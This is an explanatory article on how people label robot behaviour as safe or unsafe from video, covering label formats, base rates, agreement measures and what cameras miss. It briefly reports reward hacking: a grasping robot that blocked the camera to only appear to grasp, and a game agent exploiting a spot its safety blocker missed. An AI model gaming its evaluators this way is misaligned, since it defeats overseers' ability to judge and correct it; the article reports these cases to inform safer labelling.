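# Labelling robot behaviour as safe or unsafe from video: how reliable the judgements are and what they reveal

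## What is safety labelling from robot video, and why is it used?

In safety labelling from robot video, people watch recordings of a robot and label its behaviour in each one as safe or unsafe. Engineers use these labels to compare robots, to build alarms that warn when a robot is likely to do something unsafe, and to teach robots limits that nobody has managed to write down.

In a small Stanford University study, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) wanted a warning system for a drone that steers itself through a gate by camera. They simulated 200 flights in a photorealistic copy of a real room, with varied starting conditions. One author then watched the replays and stopped 45 flights in which the drone seemed to have veered too far to make it through the gate. For a second experiment, in which a drone crossed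 a room containing obstacles, one author watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52. Some of these drones passed too low over a table or tried to go under it, some went through a ladder instead of around it, and some came too near the gate.

### Basic terms

A drone's policy is the program that chooses its actions from what it senses. In the gate experiment, the policy is a neural network that turns a camera image and a short history of the flight into thrust and rotation. A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded run of a policy, made up of a sequence of states and actions. A state is the robot's situation at one instant. For the drone among the obstacles, the state is nine numbers giving its position, orientation and velocity. For the drone at the gate, the warning system works from a small camera image.

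The labeller is the person who watches the video and gives the verdict. A binary label is a verdict with two values, safe or unsafe. The drone labeller gave stop labels, which also mark when the run became unsafe. Labellers and automatic alarms can both make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe case they fail to flag, and a false alarm is a safe case they flag.

How much these errors matter depends on the base rate, the share of recordings that are actually unsafe. When human judgement is the only test, the share labelled unsafe has to serve as the estimate, which was 22.5 per cent for the flights at the gate. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of simulated kitchen robots, has 83 unsafe runs among 520, or 16 per cent. That total excludes 80 other runs that the annotators found ambiguous or hard to categorise. Including them would put the unsafe share between 14 per cent,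 if all 80 were counted as safe, and 27 per cent, if all were counted as unsafe.

When the base rate of unsafe runs is low, a judge can be right most of the time without catching any of them. Kim and colleagues tested several vision-language models (AI models that take images and text and answer in text) on 249 runs, of which 83 were unsafe. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got the same scores as a judge that calls every run safe would get, with 67 per cent accuracy and no unsafe runs caught. A low base rate also means that more of an alarm's warnings are false. If an alarm misses one unsafe run in ten and goes off on one safe run in ten, about 37 per cent of its warnings are false at a base rate of 16 per cent, and about 92 per cent are false at a base rate of 1 per cent.

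### Why engineers do not simply write the rule down

People use written rules to judge whether a robot's behaviour is safe where they can, because a rule is easy to check and gives the same answer every time. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, reports that such rules give strong and sometimes formal guarantees, but only if the rule, the robot's measurements and the assumed physics all fit the task.

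They often do not fit because the surroundings are too complicated to model. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that must handle deformable tissue without doing harm. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, describe a robot waiter carrying a tray through a crowded restaurant. Whether it spills depends on its speed, how the weight of the food sits on the tray and what it meets on the way. If a speed limit were the only rule, a slow robot with a badly loaded tray would count as safe.

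Checking whether the robot completed its task also misses some unsafe behaviour. In *SafeCasa*, the annotators judged 41 of the 399 successful kitchen runs unsafe. A gripper can open too early and still drop the object in the right place.

When a policy takes raw images as input, nobody can list in advance the images that will cause it to drop what it is holding. A rule about distances may also be easy to check in a simulator, which stores the exact position of every obstacle, but impossible to check on a robot that has only a camera. Feldman and colleagues mention that if the rule is known, a script can label simulated runs and a monitor can learn from those labels. Human labels are used when the rule is not known either.

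People also differ in how they want robots to move near them. Xie and colleagues suggest that some diners would feel secure with a robot waiter a foot or two away, while others would want more room. There is also no agreed height at which people like a drone to hover. *Beyond the Plane* (2025) lists one study that found a preference for chest to eye level and two that found a preference for 1.9 to 3 metres or anything above eye level, depending on the task. These studies concern comfort more than injury, and some of the variation may come from the different tasks.

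The method is attractive mainly because a labeller can apply a standard without being able to state it. Wan and colleagues regard a human verdict as the label closest to the task's actual purpose, but also as expensive, sparse and sometimes inconsistent.

### What a viewer can give

- A verdict on a whole clip asks least. For *SafeStage* (2026), a test suite for robot arms, reviewers watched each video alongside a written safety requirement for that task and answered safe or unsafe. The drone labeller judged by eye whether a flight had become unsafe.
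- A stop label adds the moment. Feldman and colleagues relied on it, since they kept a single state from each stopped flight, the last one, as their example of danger. The developers of *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robot arms, had only the outcome of each run. They gave the frames of a failed run a risk that climbs evenly from zero at the start to one at the end, wherever the trouble actually began.
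- A pairwise preference says which of two recordings is better. The viewer needs no fixed idea of how safe is safe enough, but the answer does not show whether either recording was acceptable.
- A grade puts a number on a run or on each moment of it. In reward sketching, one of the methods that Wan and colleagues describe, the viewer draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline of the video. The curve records progress towards the goal, so it would need a new instruction before it could record danger.
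- A written reason says what was wrong. *SafeCasa* attaches one to each run. For a pear that the robot let go too early, the reason given is that the pear left the gripper before reaching a stable placement.

Binary labels are popular even though grades carry more information. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, argue that people find it more natural to give a yes or no, and they also work out what is lost by using such labels. To illustrate the loss with distance, suppose a labeller calls a robot safe when it passes a person at 2.0 and 1.8 metres, and unsafe at 0.6 and 0.4 metres. The limit could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.8 metres. If the labeller had instead given scores that changed linearly with distance, a few of them would be enough to estimate where safe becomes unsafe.

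All these forms of feedback require less from a person than showing the robot what to do. A demonstration requires someone who can perform the task, and careful demonstrators stay out of danger, so their recordings contain few examples of what to avoid. Someone who takes over the controls can correct the robot when it needs correcting, but has to be present, quick and able to drive it. Xie and colleagues make this easier by asking only for a direction, such as "left", and not a distance. Stopping a video requires no flying skill, but it doesn't show where the drone should have gone instead.

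### From choosing clips to setting limits

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings for some years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach work for much more complex behaviour. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Christiano and colleagues withheld that reward and had people compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long. A second program learned to predict people's choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, and about 700 comparisons brought simulated robots close to the performance they reached with the true reward. A one-legged robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, and one of them judged the clips for two of the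 standard robot tasks.

This method made it possible to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or define. The group found that people could give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores, and their model allowed for a labeller who answers at random one time in ten. They were not teaching safety, however, because a bad clip only lowered a score and no behaviour was forbidden.

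In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers watched programs learn three Atari video games and blocked each action they judged catastrophic before it took effect. A classifier, the "Blocker", learned from the record of blocked and permitted actions and replaced the humans after four and a half hours. No catastrophes happened in two of the games. In the third, Road Runner, where the ways to die were more varied, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

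The same paper estimated how much human time it takes to label enough catastrophes to train the classifier. It multiplied the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. For the game Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Labelling takes much longer when the policy is already fairly safe, because catastrophes are rarer. Once the program had learned to avoid the danger, it tried a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

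Blocking also requires a person who watches live. Bennett and colleagues instead had the robot ask its questions between runs. Their example is a vacuuming robot that should keep off stairs and electrical cords and away from its owner's belongings. Their algorithm asks about a situation only if, among the safety rules that fit all earlier answers, some class it as safe and others as unsafe. They prove that the robot never acts unsafely while it learns, assuming that the labeller is never wrong, the candidate rules include the right one, and the robot has a fallback known to be safe, such as standing still. Xie and colleagues then used tens of corrections from real users to teach safety limits in two simulated games and to a robot arm that pours water. The drone study again used recorded video, with a few dozen stop labels, and added conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a small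 sample to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

### Scoring a policy and training one

A team can use labels to score a finished policy by counting its unsafe runs. It can also use them to train a new policy or a monitor that watches the existing policy at work. The same labelling mistake does different harm in each case.

Suppose a labeller misses 10 per cent of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe ones. It will label 22 per cent of runs unsafe for a policy that is unsafe in 20 per cent of them, and 13.5 per cent for a policy that is unsafe in 10 per cent. Both figures are too high, but the safer policy still ranks first. Wan and colleagues argue more generally that errors average out when nobody selected the recordings with the judge's weaknesses in mind. The ranking can be wrong, however, if the error rates differ between policies. If the worse policy mostly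 fails out of the camera's view, so that the labeller misses 70 per cent of its unsafe runs, only 10 per cent of its runs will be labelled unsafe and it will appear to be the safer policy.

Labelling errors do not average out when the labels are used for training, because training favours any behaviour that is judged good, even by mistake. *OpenAI's Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Someone scoring a finished policy might mislabel a few such clips, but during training each mistaken approval made the robot more likely to repeat the trick. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

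Something similar happened in Road Runner. The first Blocker kept deaths low for most of 16 million frames. Then the program found a corner of the screen where dying earned it extra points and the Blocker failed to react. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in their 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, though retraining itself may explain part of that improvement.

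A monitor passes on its labeller's blind spots in a less obvious way. The warning system of Feldman and colleagues is guaranteed to miss, on average, no more than a chosen share of the runs that its labeller would have stopped. This guarantee does not cover hazards that the labeller never notices.

Some studies use human judgements both to train a policy and to evaluate it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) used human feedback to train a simulated driving policy and human evaluators to judge how safely it drove. If the trainers and evaluators overlook the same hazard, the policy may not learn to avoid it, and the evaluators will not report the problem.

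How far labels can be relied on therefore depends first on whether the judgements are stable. One author labelled all 52 of the stopped drone flights, so the data can't show whether that author would stop the same 52 a week later, or whether a colleague would. *SafeCasa* had two annotators, but they worked on different kitchen tasks, so no run was labelled twice. Reliance on labels also depends on how much they reveal about the labeller's safety preference, the underlying view of which behaviour is acceptable. Each label is only a sample of that preference. A drone stopped for passing too close above a table may have been too low, too fast for that height, or pointed the wrong way, but the label is "unsafe" in every case.

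## What exactly does a labeller judge, and what can a video show?

A labeller who calls a run unsafe may mean that it did harm, that it nearly did harm, that it broke a stated rule, or that it would have made someone nearby uneasy. One task in *SafeStage*, the test suite for robot arms, shows how these meanings differ. The arm has to move a dumbbell without bringing it too close to a fragile pair of glasses. Suppose it carries the dumbbell low over the glasses, touches nothing and puts the dumbbell down in the right place.

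### Four meanings of "unsafe"

If "unsafe" means that harm occurred, this run was safe, because the glasses are intact. Harm is the easiest of the four to check, but a label based on it depends partly on luck. The same movement with a slightly looser grip could have broken a glass.

If "unsafe" includes near misses, the labeller has to judge how likely the dumbbell was to fall. That depends on the grip and the weight, and the video shows only one outcome. People also tend to confuse how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025), people watched videos of self-driving cars that ended just before something went wrong. Their ratings of overall risk followed the expected severity of an incident (regression weight 0.77) much more closely than its probability (0.30). A labeller with the same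 habit might call the dumbbell run unsafe because a fall would smash the glasses, even if the arm was very unlikely to drop anything.

Labellers don't have to guess when the rule is stated. For tasks of this kind, *SafeStage* defines a three-dimensional zone around and above the protected object, and the run counts as a violation if the dumbbell enters it. Under this rule, the low pass is unsafe even though nothing broke. But somebody still had to choose the size of the zone, and a rule about the glasses doesn't cover a dumbbell that scratches the table.

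The owner of the glasses might feel uneasy regardless of the rule. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, define perceived danger as the anticipation of harm from a real or imagined encounter. They tested 21 people with a four-legged robot that walked towards them and dropped a screwdriver about a metre away. The participants knew that the robot could not reach them and that an emergency stop was ready. They still rated the robot as more dangerous at 2 metres per second than at 0.5, by 2.37 to 2.09 on a six-point scale. The difference is small, as the team expected from such a harmless set-up, but the robot posed almost no actual danger at either speed.

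Some labels fit none of these meanings exactly. The drone labeller in the Stanford study, for example, stopped flights that looked unlikely to make it through the gate. This is a prediction of failure, so it is closest to a near miss.

When a team doesn't say which meaning it wants, two labellers can give the dumbbell run opposite labels even if neither has overlooked anything. In the data, their disagreement looks the same as one caused by a mistake.

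### Success and safety as separate questions

The dumbbell run also completed its task, and many scoring systems would record only that. *SafeStage* tests how often robots complete tasks unsafely. In one task, the arm must put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is standing on top of the can. If the policy simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check still passes the run because the can reaches the plate.

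The suite has 97 simulated tasks, and each can be completed both safely and unsafely. Its developers sort them by the earliest point at which safety should have changed what the robot did:

- Initial-state hazards (27 tasks) are already in the scene, like the bottle on the can. The violation happens when the arm commits to moving the can. Lifting it counts, but taking hold of it does not, unless that already upsets the bottle.
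- Execution-time hazards (40 tasks) arise on the way. The arm may knock over a stack of cans while carrying an apple, or take the dumbbell too close to the glasses.
- Final-state hazards (30 tasks) remain after the job is done, such as a bottle left too near the edge of a shelf. The simulation runs for five more seconds after the robot succeeds, to see whether anything slides or falls.

The developers tested four policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Two, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, output actions directly, while DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy also predict what will happen next. None was trained on these tasks. Each policy attempted each task 30 times, for a total of 11,640 runs per wording of the instructions. Software with access to the simulator's exact positions and contacts scored every run, and people labelled 240 of them as a check.

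With the default instructions, the policies completed the task in 33.7 per cent of runs but did so safely in only 9.8 per cent. About 71 per cent of the successful runs broke the safety condition. The share was about 87 per cent for initial-state hazards, 51 per cent for execution-time hazards and 84 per cent for final-state hazards. A general reminder to work safely made almost no difference. When the instructions described the specific hazard, success fell to 22 per cent of runs, and 73 per cent of those successes were still unsafe.

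*SafeStage* includes only tasks that have a direct and unsafe way to reach the goal, so the 71 per cent does not estimate how often robots are unsafe in ordinary use. The share was about 10 per cent in *SafeCasa*'s simulated kitchens, where the tasks, policies and standards were different.

A low violation rate can also mislead. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest rate of final-state violations, at 39 per cent, but it completed only about 11 per cent of all runs. The developers note that it may have looked safer because it rarely got as far as putting the object down. Labellers therefore need to record success and safety separately, and comparisons between policies need to include both.

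### Choices in a labelling protocol

Before labelling starts, the team has to decide how much of a run each label covers. One label per clip is quick to collect, but it doesn't show how long the danger lasted. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) cut videos of 105 simulated motorway events into six-second clips and asked 2,164 people to rate the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10, which gave 141,628 ratings. It then used a model to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell within the clips.

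Two clips of a car reacting to the vehicle ahead had similar estimated peak risks, 5.4 and 5.1. In the first, the car followed too closely throughout, and the average risk was also 5.4. In the second, the car ahead braked suddenly, the risk passed quickly and the average was 2.8. Nobody directly rated how the risk changed during these clips. But in a test of the method on nine events that 25 people had rated continuously in a driving simulator, the estimated and rated risk curves had an average correlation of 0.72.

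Shorter segments show more precisely when the trouble occurs, but they need more labels and give the labeller less context. They also need a rule for mixed segments, such as counting a whole segment as unsafe if any moment in it is. A stop label needs no such rule, but it doesn't show what would have followed. Continuous ratings avoid both problems. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) gave factory workers a pressure-sensitive trigger to squeeze harder as an automated vehicle seemed more threatening. This produces a curve for each encounter, but someone still has to decide how hard a squeeze counts as "unsafe".

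The wording of the question matters as much as the length of the clip. The *SafeStage* reviewers had a written requirement to judge by, while Molan and colleagues, who were studying unease, told viewers to answer as if they were the person in the video. A written rule gets everyone to answer the same question, but it covers only the hazards its author thought of. A reviewer checking whether the bottle was moved first may have no way to report that the arm also hit a lamp. A protocol can fix this by asking first about the rule and then whether anything else looked unsafe.

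The team must also choose the instant to label. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) distinguishes a hazard, a possible source of harm, from danger, which is physical harm that has become visible. In the coffee-can task, the hazard exists from the first frame, the arm is committed once it lifts the can, and the danger becomes visible when the bottle falls. An alarm trained on labels placed at the fall will go off too late, while one trained on labels placed at the first frame will treat a robot that has not moved as unsafe. For this task, the most useful label comes just before the lift, while the arm can still put the can down or leave it alone.

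It is hard to label a video as unsafe before anything has gone wrong. Xiang and colleagues took 40 driving videos in which the car did something abnormal, such as braking sharply or drifting across its lane, and cut a second version of each to end 0.4 seconds before the event. Different people watched the two versions and returned 421 usable surveys. The average risk rating was 4.01 out of 7 for the shortened videos and 4.61 for the full ones. Only 61 of the 189 people who saw a shortened video expected anything to happen. Because every video led up to an incident, the experiment can't measure how often viewers would predict one that never came. The results do suggest that labellers who have seen the ending will mark some moments as unsafe that they would have let pass at the time. A team that wants labels for early warning may need to hide the ending, or let labellers see it and then ask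 them to go back and mark the earliest visible sign of trouble.

Labellers should not know which policy made a clip, because someone who expects the new version to be better may judge it more leniently. Even with the name removed, a jerky or hesitant way of moving can reveal the policy. Showing the clips in random order helps. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), each online participant saw ten clips of a mobile robot's original behaviour and ten of altered behaviour, in random order. They rated competence, but the same procedure would work for safety. The *SafeStage* reviewers did not see the software's verdict, which could have influenced their own.

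Researchers recruit different kinds of people for this work. Many robot-learning teams use one of their own members, who knows the robot well but also knows what result the team hopes for. Xiang and colleagues paid online workers with driving licences 50 cents each, and rejected anyone who misreported the weather or the number of roads in the video. Howey and colleagues recruited workers from vehicle assembly and internal logistics, because university students, the usual participants, have little experience of factory floors.

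Training can be as short as the single example video in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, which got people used to seeing the scene from above. For the more detailed job of describing what went wrong in each driving video, two members of Xiang's team labelled 50 videos, discussed their differences and agreed on a standard. They then trained four students to label the rest and reviewed all the results.

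As quality checks, He and colleagues excluded people who finished implausibly fast and removed sets of ratings that did not fit the group's pattern for an event. The second check makes the remaining data more consistent, but it may also discard ratings from people who paid attention and saw the risk differently.

### What the camera leaves out

Even a well-instructed labeller can judge only what the video shows. *SafeStage* counts a contact when the force exceeds 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-gram object, and lasts for several frames. Its software reads that force from the simulator, but a viewer has to infer it from whether something moves, so a hard push against a heavy vase can look like a light touch. *SafeStage* therefore treats the human labels as a visual check, not an error-free record of what happened, and warns that brief contacts, small breaches of clearance and subtle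 changes in position may be hard to see on video.

Brief contacts can be missing from the recording. A camera recording at 24 frames per second captures a frame about every 42 milliseconds, so a tap that lasts 20 milliseconds can fall between two frames.

Clearance is hard to judge because a single camera flattens depth. A dumbbell that passes ten centimetres above the glasses and one that passes well in front of them can cover the same part of the image. OpenAI's labellers misjudged depth in this way when the gripper only appeared to grasp its object. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of people who controlled a robot remotely, two participants had trouble judging depth through the video feed and felt less in control as a result. Vo and Phung wanted to measure whether a robot arm was moving towards or away from visible harm, but the videos did not contain the distances, so they estimated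 depth from the images and rebuilt each scene in a simulator. A second camera at right angles to the first, or a measured distance printed on the screen, would settle many such cases.

Heat usually doesn't show in an ordinary colour image, so a hot pan looks like a cold one. Many recordings have no sound, so a labeller can't hear a gripper scraping or an overloaded motor whining. Video also misses whatever happens outside the frame. Xiang and colleagues note that the videos they collected, which were filmed from the driver's seat, do not show the driver's state or how surrounding vehicles responded.

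Simulated videos leave out even more. *SafeStage* acknowledges that its simulator doesn't fully reproduce material damage, deformation, sensor noise or errors in the robot's motors. Glasses that would crack in a real kitchen may slide intact across a simulated table, so a labeller looking for harm will see none.

Videos made by generative AI have a further weakness, because they don't record a physical event and so have no true forces or distances to check a label against. Vo and Phung used 306 household videos from one dataset of this kind and 1,200 robot videos from another to test whether robot policies react internally to danger. Some of the apparent reaction came from generated videos drifting away from their starting image, and some came from ordinary motion. When they controlled for elapsed time, object motion and changes in appearance, the difference near the moment of harm shrank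 to about a third of its original size. Human viewers could be misled in a similar way if the unsafe clips in a dataset have more sudden movement or more visual glitches than the safe ones.

### Filmed robots and real ones

A recording also removes the experience of standing next to the robot. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) lists motor noise and the "psychological weight" of a robot's presence among the things missing from video, but adds that recent meta-analyses find subtle, context-dependent differences between live and online studies. *Point of View* (2026) used virtual reality to study pedestrians, partly to keep such influences out. According to the paper, a real robot's sound, presence and perceived risk might strengthen people's reactions but make the experiment harder to repeat.

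Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006) made an early direct comparison in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*. Fifteen people sat in a mock living room while a robot brought them a television remote, approaching from the front, the left or the right. They also watched a film of an actor in the same situation, and about half of them saw the film first. The film switched between an outside view and the view from the chair.

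People gave the same answer both times in 87 per cent of cases when asked about the robot's speed, and in 85 per cent when asked which approach they liked least. When they were asked whether the robot stopped too close, too far away or about right, their answers matched in only 60 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the direction.

The 85 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 13 people, 11 liked the front approach least when they met the robot, and 11 did when they watched the film. Two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would match about 74 per cent of the time. For speed, chance agreement would be about 47 per cent, so the agreement found there is stronger evidence. The lower agreement on stopping distance matters most for safety labels, because the dumbbell rule depends on distance. The group was also small and consisted mostly of computer science researchers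 or students of artificial intelligence.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people rated a robot arm's movements live and then on video. The timing of the movements affected how lifelike and intelligent the arm seemed in person, but the effects were weaker on video and none of the overall scores differed significantly. Ten people are too few to rule out an effect, and the effects may have been weaker on video partly because people had already seen the movements.

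Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, had a better result with video shot from a passer-by's viewpoint. They showed 385 people online a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door, and varied whether it spoke, turned its head, did both or did neither. A test of two of these behaviours with 26 people at a real door confirmed the online findings. The study measured how socially intelligent the robot seemed and whether people would help it. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) measured trust and engagement with a museum robot that people met in person, in virtual reality or on a screen. Howey and colleagues cite this work as evidence that trust and engagement carry over well between such settings.

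Howey and colleagues had ten workers stand still while a large warehouse vehicle steered around them on a close, medium or wide path, both in reality and in a virtual copy. Safety ratings rose as the path widened in both settings, but they averaged 0.7 points lower in virtual reality on a five-point scale, and the vehicle seemed closer and faster there. Three workers felt less safe in virtual reality even though they knew that nothing could hit them. The three paths ranked the same in both settings, but any fixed cut-off for "unsafe" would have caught more runs in the virtual version, which is a problem for safe-or-unsafe labels. However, a headset differs from a video on a screen, and ten people give only a rough estimate.

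Studies of driving have found a similar shift. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, 14 observers who watched videos filmed from the driver's position gave higher risk ratings than people who travelled the same roads, and those who drove gave the lowest. A closely related report, *Drivers' perceptions of risk on rural New Zealand roads*, found that drivers gave significantly lower ratings than either passengers or video viewers. Passengers were in the car too, so watching on a screen cannot explain the whole gap, and both reports attribute much of it to being in control. This matters more when a labeller stands in for a robot's operator, who may find the same run less alarming, than when the labeller stands in for a bystander, who has no control either. He and colleagues, whose viewers could neither steer nor feel the car brake, recommend comparing ratings between moments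 rather than relying on their absolute level.

None of these experiments asked for a yes-or-no verdict on safety, and most measured comfort, trust or general impressions, so they apply mainly to labels that record unease. A labeller may judge a near miss or a broken clearance rule better from video than in person, because video can be paused and replayed, but only if the camera angle shows the gap.

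## How far do labellers agree with each other, with instruments and with AI judges?

Two people may judge the same video of a robot differently, and one person may judge it differently on another day. To measure how often people disagree, researchers have several people label the same clips. They also compare people's labels with readings from an instrument, such as a simulator that records every position and contact, or with a vision-language model's answers.

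### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of clips on which two labellers give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two labellers ignore the video and each call 90 per cent of clips safe at random. Both will say "safe" on 81 per cent of clips and "unsafe" on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each labeller uses each verdict:

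kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two inattentive labellers get 0, because their observed and expected agreement are both 82 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B also gets 0 for its verdicts on the *SafeCasa* kitchen runs, because it does no better than a judge who calls every run safe.

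In Woods and colleagues' comparison of live and filmed robots, raw agreement was nearly the same for speed and for the least-liked approach, but kappa was about 0.75 for speed and about 0.4 for the approach.

Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle, but it can handle any number of labellers, clips that some of them skipped, and graded scales. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement that chance would produce, and subtracts the result from 1. On a five-point severity scale, alpha can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, while ordinary kappa counts both as equally large.

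Kappa and alpha measure agreement, not accuracy. When OpenAI's gripper only appeared to grasp its object, two labellers watching from the same camera angle could have agreed perfectly and both been wrong. Disagreement does set a minimum for the error rate. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two labellers disagree on 10 per cent of clips, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 5 per cent. The average could be much higher, because both labellers may also be wrong on clips where they agree.

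### People compared with a simulator

*SafeStage* compared reviewers' labels for 240 video clips, 80 for each type of hazard, with the verdicts of scoring software. Reviewers agreed with 95.81 per cent of the software's "unsafe" verdicts (its precision), and the software flagged 98.77 per cent of the clips that reviewers labelled unsafe (its recall).

The developers do not report kappa, so the counts and kappas below are calculated from their published results. Only one set of whole-number counts fits the percentages for the three hazard types and for the whole set.

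| Type of hazard | Both say unsafe | Only software says unsafe | Only reviewer says unsafe | Both say safe | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state | 73 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 97.50% | 0.82 |
| Execution-time | 54 | 3 | 1 | 22 | 95.00% | 0.88 |
| Final-state | 33 | 2 | 1 | 44 | 96.25% | 0.92 |
| All clips | 160 | 7 | 2 | 71 | 96.25% | 0.91 |

The reviewers and the software agreed on 231 of the 240 clips, or 96.3 per cent. The software labelled 69.6 per cent of the clips unsafe and the reviewers 67.5 per cent. At those rates, both would label a clip unsafe by chance 47.0 per cent of the time and safe 9.9 per cent of the time, for an expected agreement of 56.9 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.963 − 0.569) / (1 − 0.569), or about 0.91.

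Initial-state hazards have the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. Nearly all of those clips are unsafe, so chance would produce agreement on 86 per cent of them. Their kappa also depends on very few clips. If the software had flagged one of the five clips that both sides called safe, kappa would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.71. The same change among the final-state clips would have lowered kappa there only from 0.92 to 0.90.

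By the software's standard, the reviewers missed 4.2 per cent of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm on 2.7 per cent of safe ones. If those rates held for a robot that is usually safe, with only 1 per cent of its runs unsafe, raw agreement would still be 97 per cent, but kappa would be only 0.40.

In seven of the nine disagreements, the software labelled the clip "unsafe" and the reviewer labelled it "safe". People might well overlook light contacts and small breaches of clearance on video. But if both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18 per cent of the time. The software may also be wrong, since someone had to choose its thresholds. Watching the nine clips again with the force and distance readings on screen would probably settle most of the disagreements.

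The reviewers and the software applied the same written requirement, so the high kappa shows that people can apply a stated rule to a visible event much as software does. The developers compared people only with the software, so the result doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree with each other.

A simulator's result can be hard to confirm by eye even when nobody has made a mistake. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 124,354 simulated robot runs, including one that the simulator recorded as a success although the last available view still shows the robot holding the bread it was meant to put in a pan. A labeller with only the video couldn't confirm that the robot had let go of the bread or that the pan was supporting it.

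### Two people watching the same clip

*ROBOGAZE* (2026) provides a much larger comparison between people. It tests ways of finding errors in videos made by world models, which are AI models that generate a video of what a robot would do, usually from a starting image and an instruction. Two annotators independently labelled each of 914 clips, which lasted from 5 to 149 seconds.

The annotators looked for failures, meaning any visible departure from a correct and physically plausible performance of the task. For example, a robot might pick up the wrong object, a hand might pass through a cup, or an arm might stretch. The paper explicitly excludes safety from its definition, so the results show how reliably people notice visible events but don't directly show which events they would call unsafe.

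The team took several steps to help the annotators agree. All seven had backgrounds in robotics, computer vision or mechanical engineering. They trained for four hours and practised on 30 clips, and their codebook explained how to distinguish the types of failure that people most often confused. Each annotator spent about 24 times as long on a clip as it took to play, rewatching it and slowing it down to mark where each failure began and ended.

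Even so, the annotators' kappa was 0.74 on whether a clip contained a failure. In the finished dataset, 77 per cent of clips contain one. If both annotators flagged about that share, they agreed on roughly 91 per cent of clips and disagreed on about 84 clips.

Agreement fell as the clips got longer. Kappa was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds, 0.71 for 15 to 40 seconds, 0.67 for 40 to 80 seconds and 0.63 for longer clips. The last group has only 35 clips, so its figure is rough, but the decline is steady. An annotator can overlook more in a long clip, and a labeller who watches it once at normal speed would probably do worse than these annotators.

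Agreement also varied with the type of failure. Kappa was 0.81 for departures from the instruction, such as using the wrong object, but 0.63 for physically implausible events and 0.58 for problems with the picture. Judging whether two solid objects briefly passed through each other can depend on depth and on a few frames, as can judging whether a dumbbell touched a pair of glasses.

Three senior annotators labelled 180 of the clips, and they agreed less as the questions became more detailed. Their kappa was 0.76 for whether a failure occurred, 0.68 for which of six broad categories it belonged to, and 0.58 for which of 30 exact types it was. Much of the disagreement about exact types came from a few pairs of similar types, such as an object changing shape and an object changing colour or texture. Most of these disagreements matter only to an engineer who wants to fix the cause of a failure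 rather than just know that one occurred.

For severity, alpha was 0.58 across all 914 clips and 0.46 for the longest ones. The five-point scale ran from cosmetic flaws to physically impossible events that invalidated the whole performance, so it measured damage to the video's usefulness rather than danger to anyone. Alpha also counts a failure that only one annotator noticed as a disagreement, so some of the disagreement comes from missed failures rather than different ratings of the same failure.

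Annotators who found the same failure often placed it at slightly different times. *ROBOGAZE* measures this by dividing the time both annotators marked by the total time either marked. If one marks seconds 2 to 4 and the other marks seconds 3 to 5, the result is one-third. The average was 0.61 overall and 0.50 for the longest clips. Two people who both call a run unsafe may therefore give it different stop labels.

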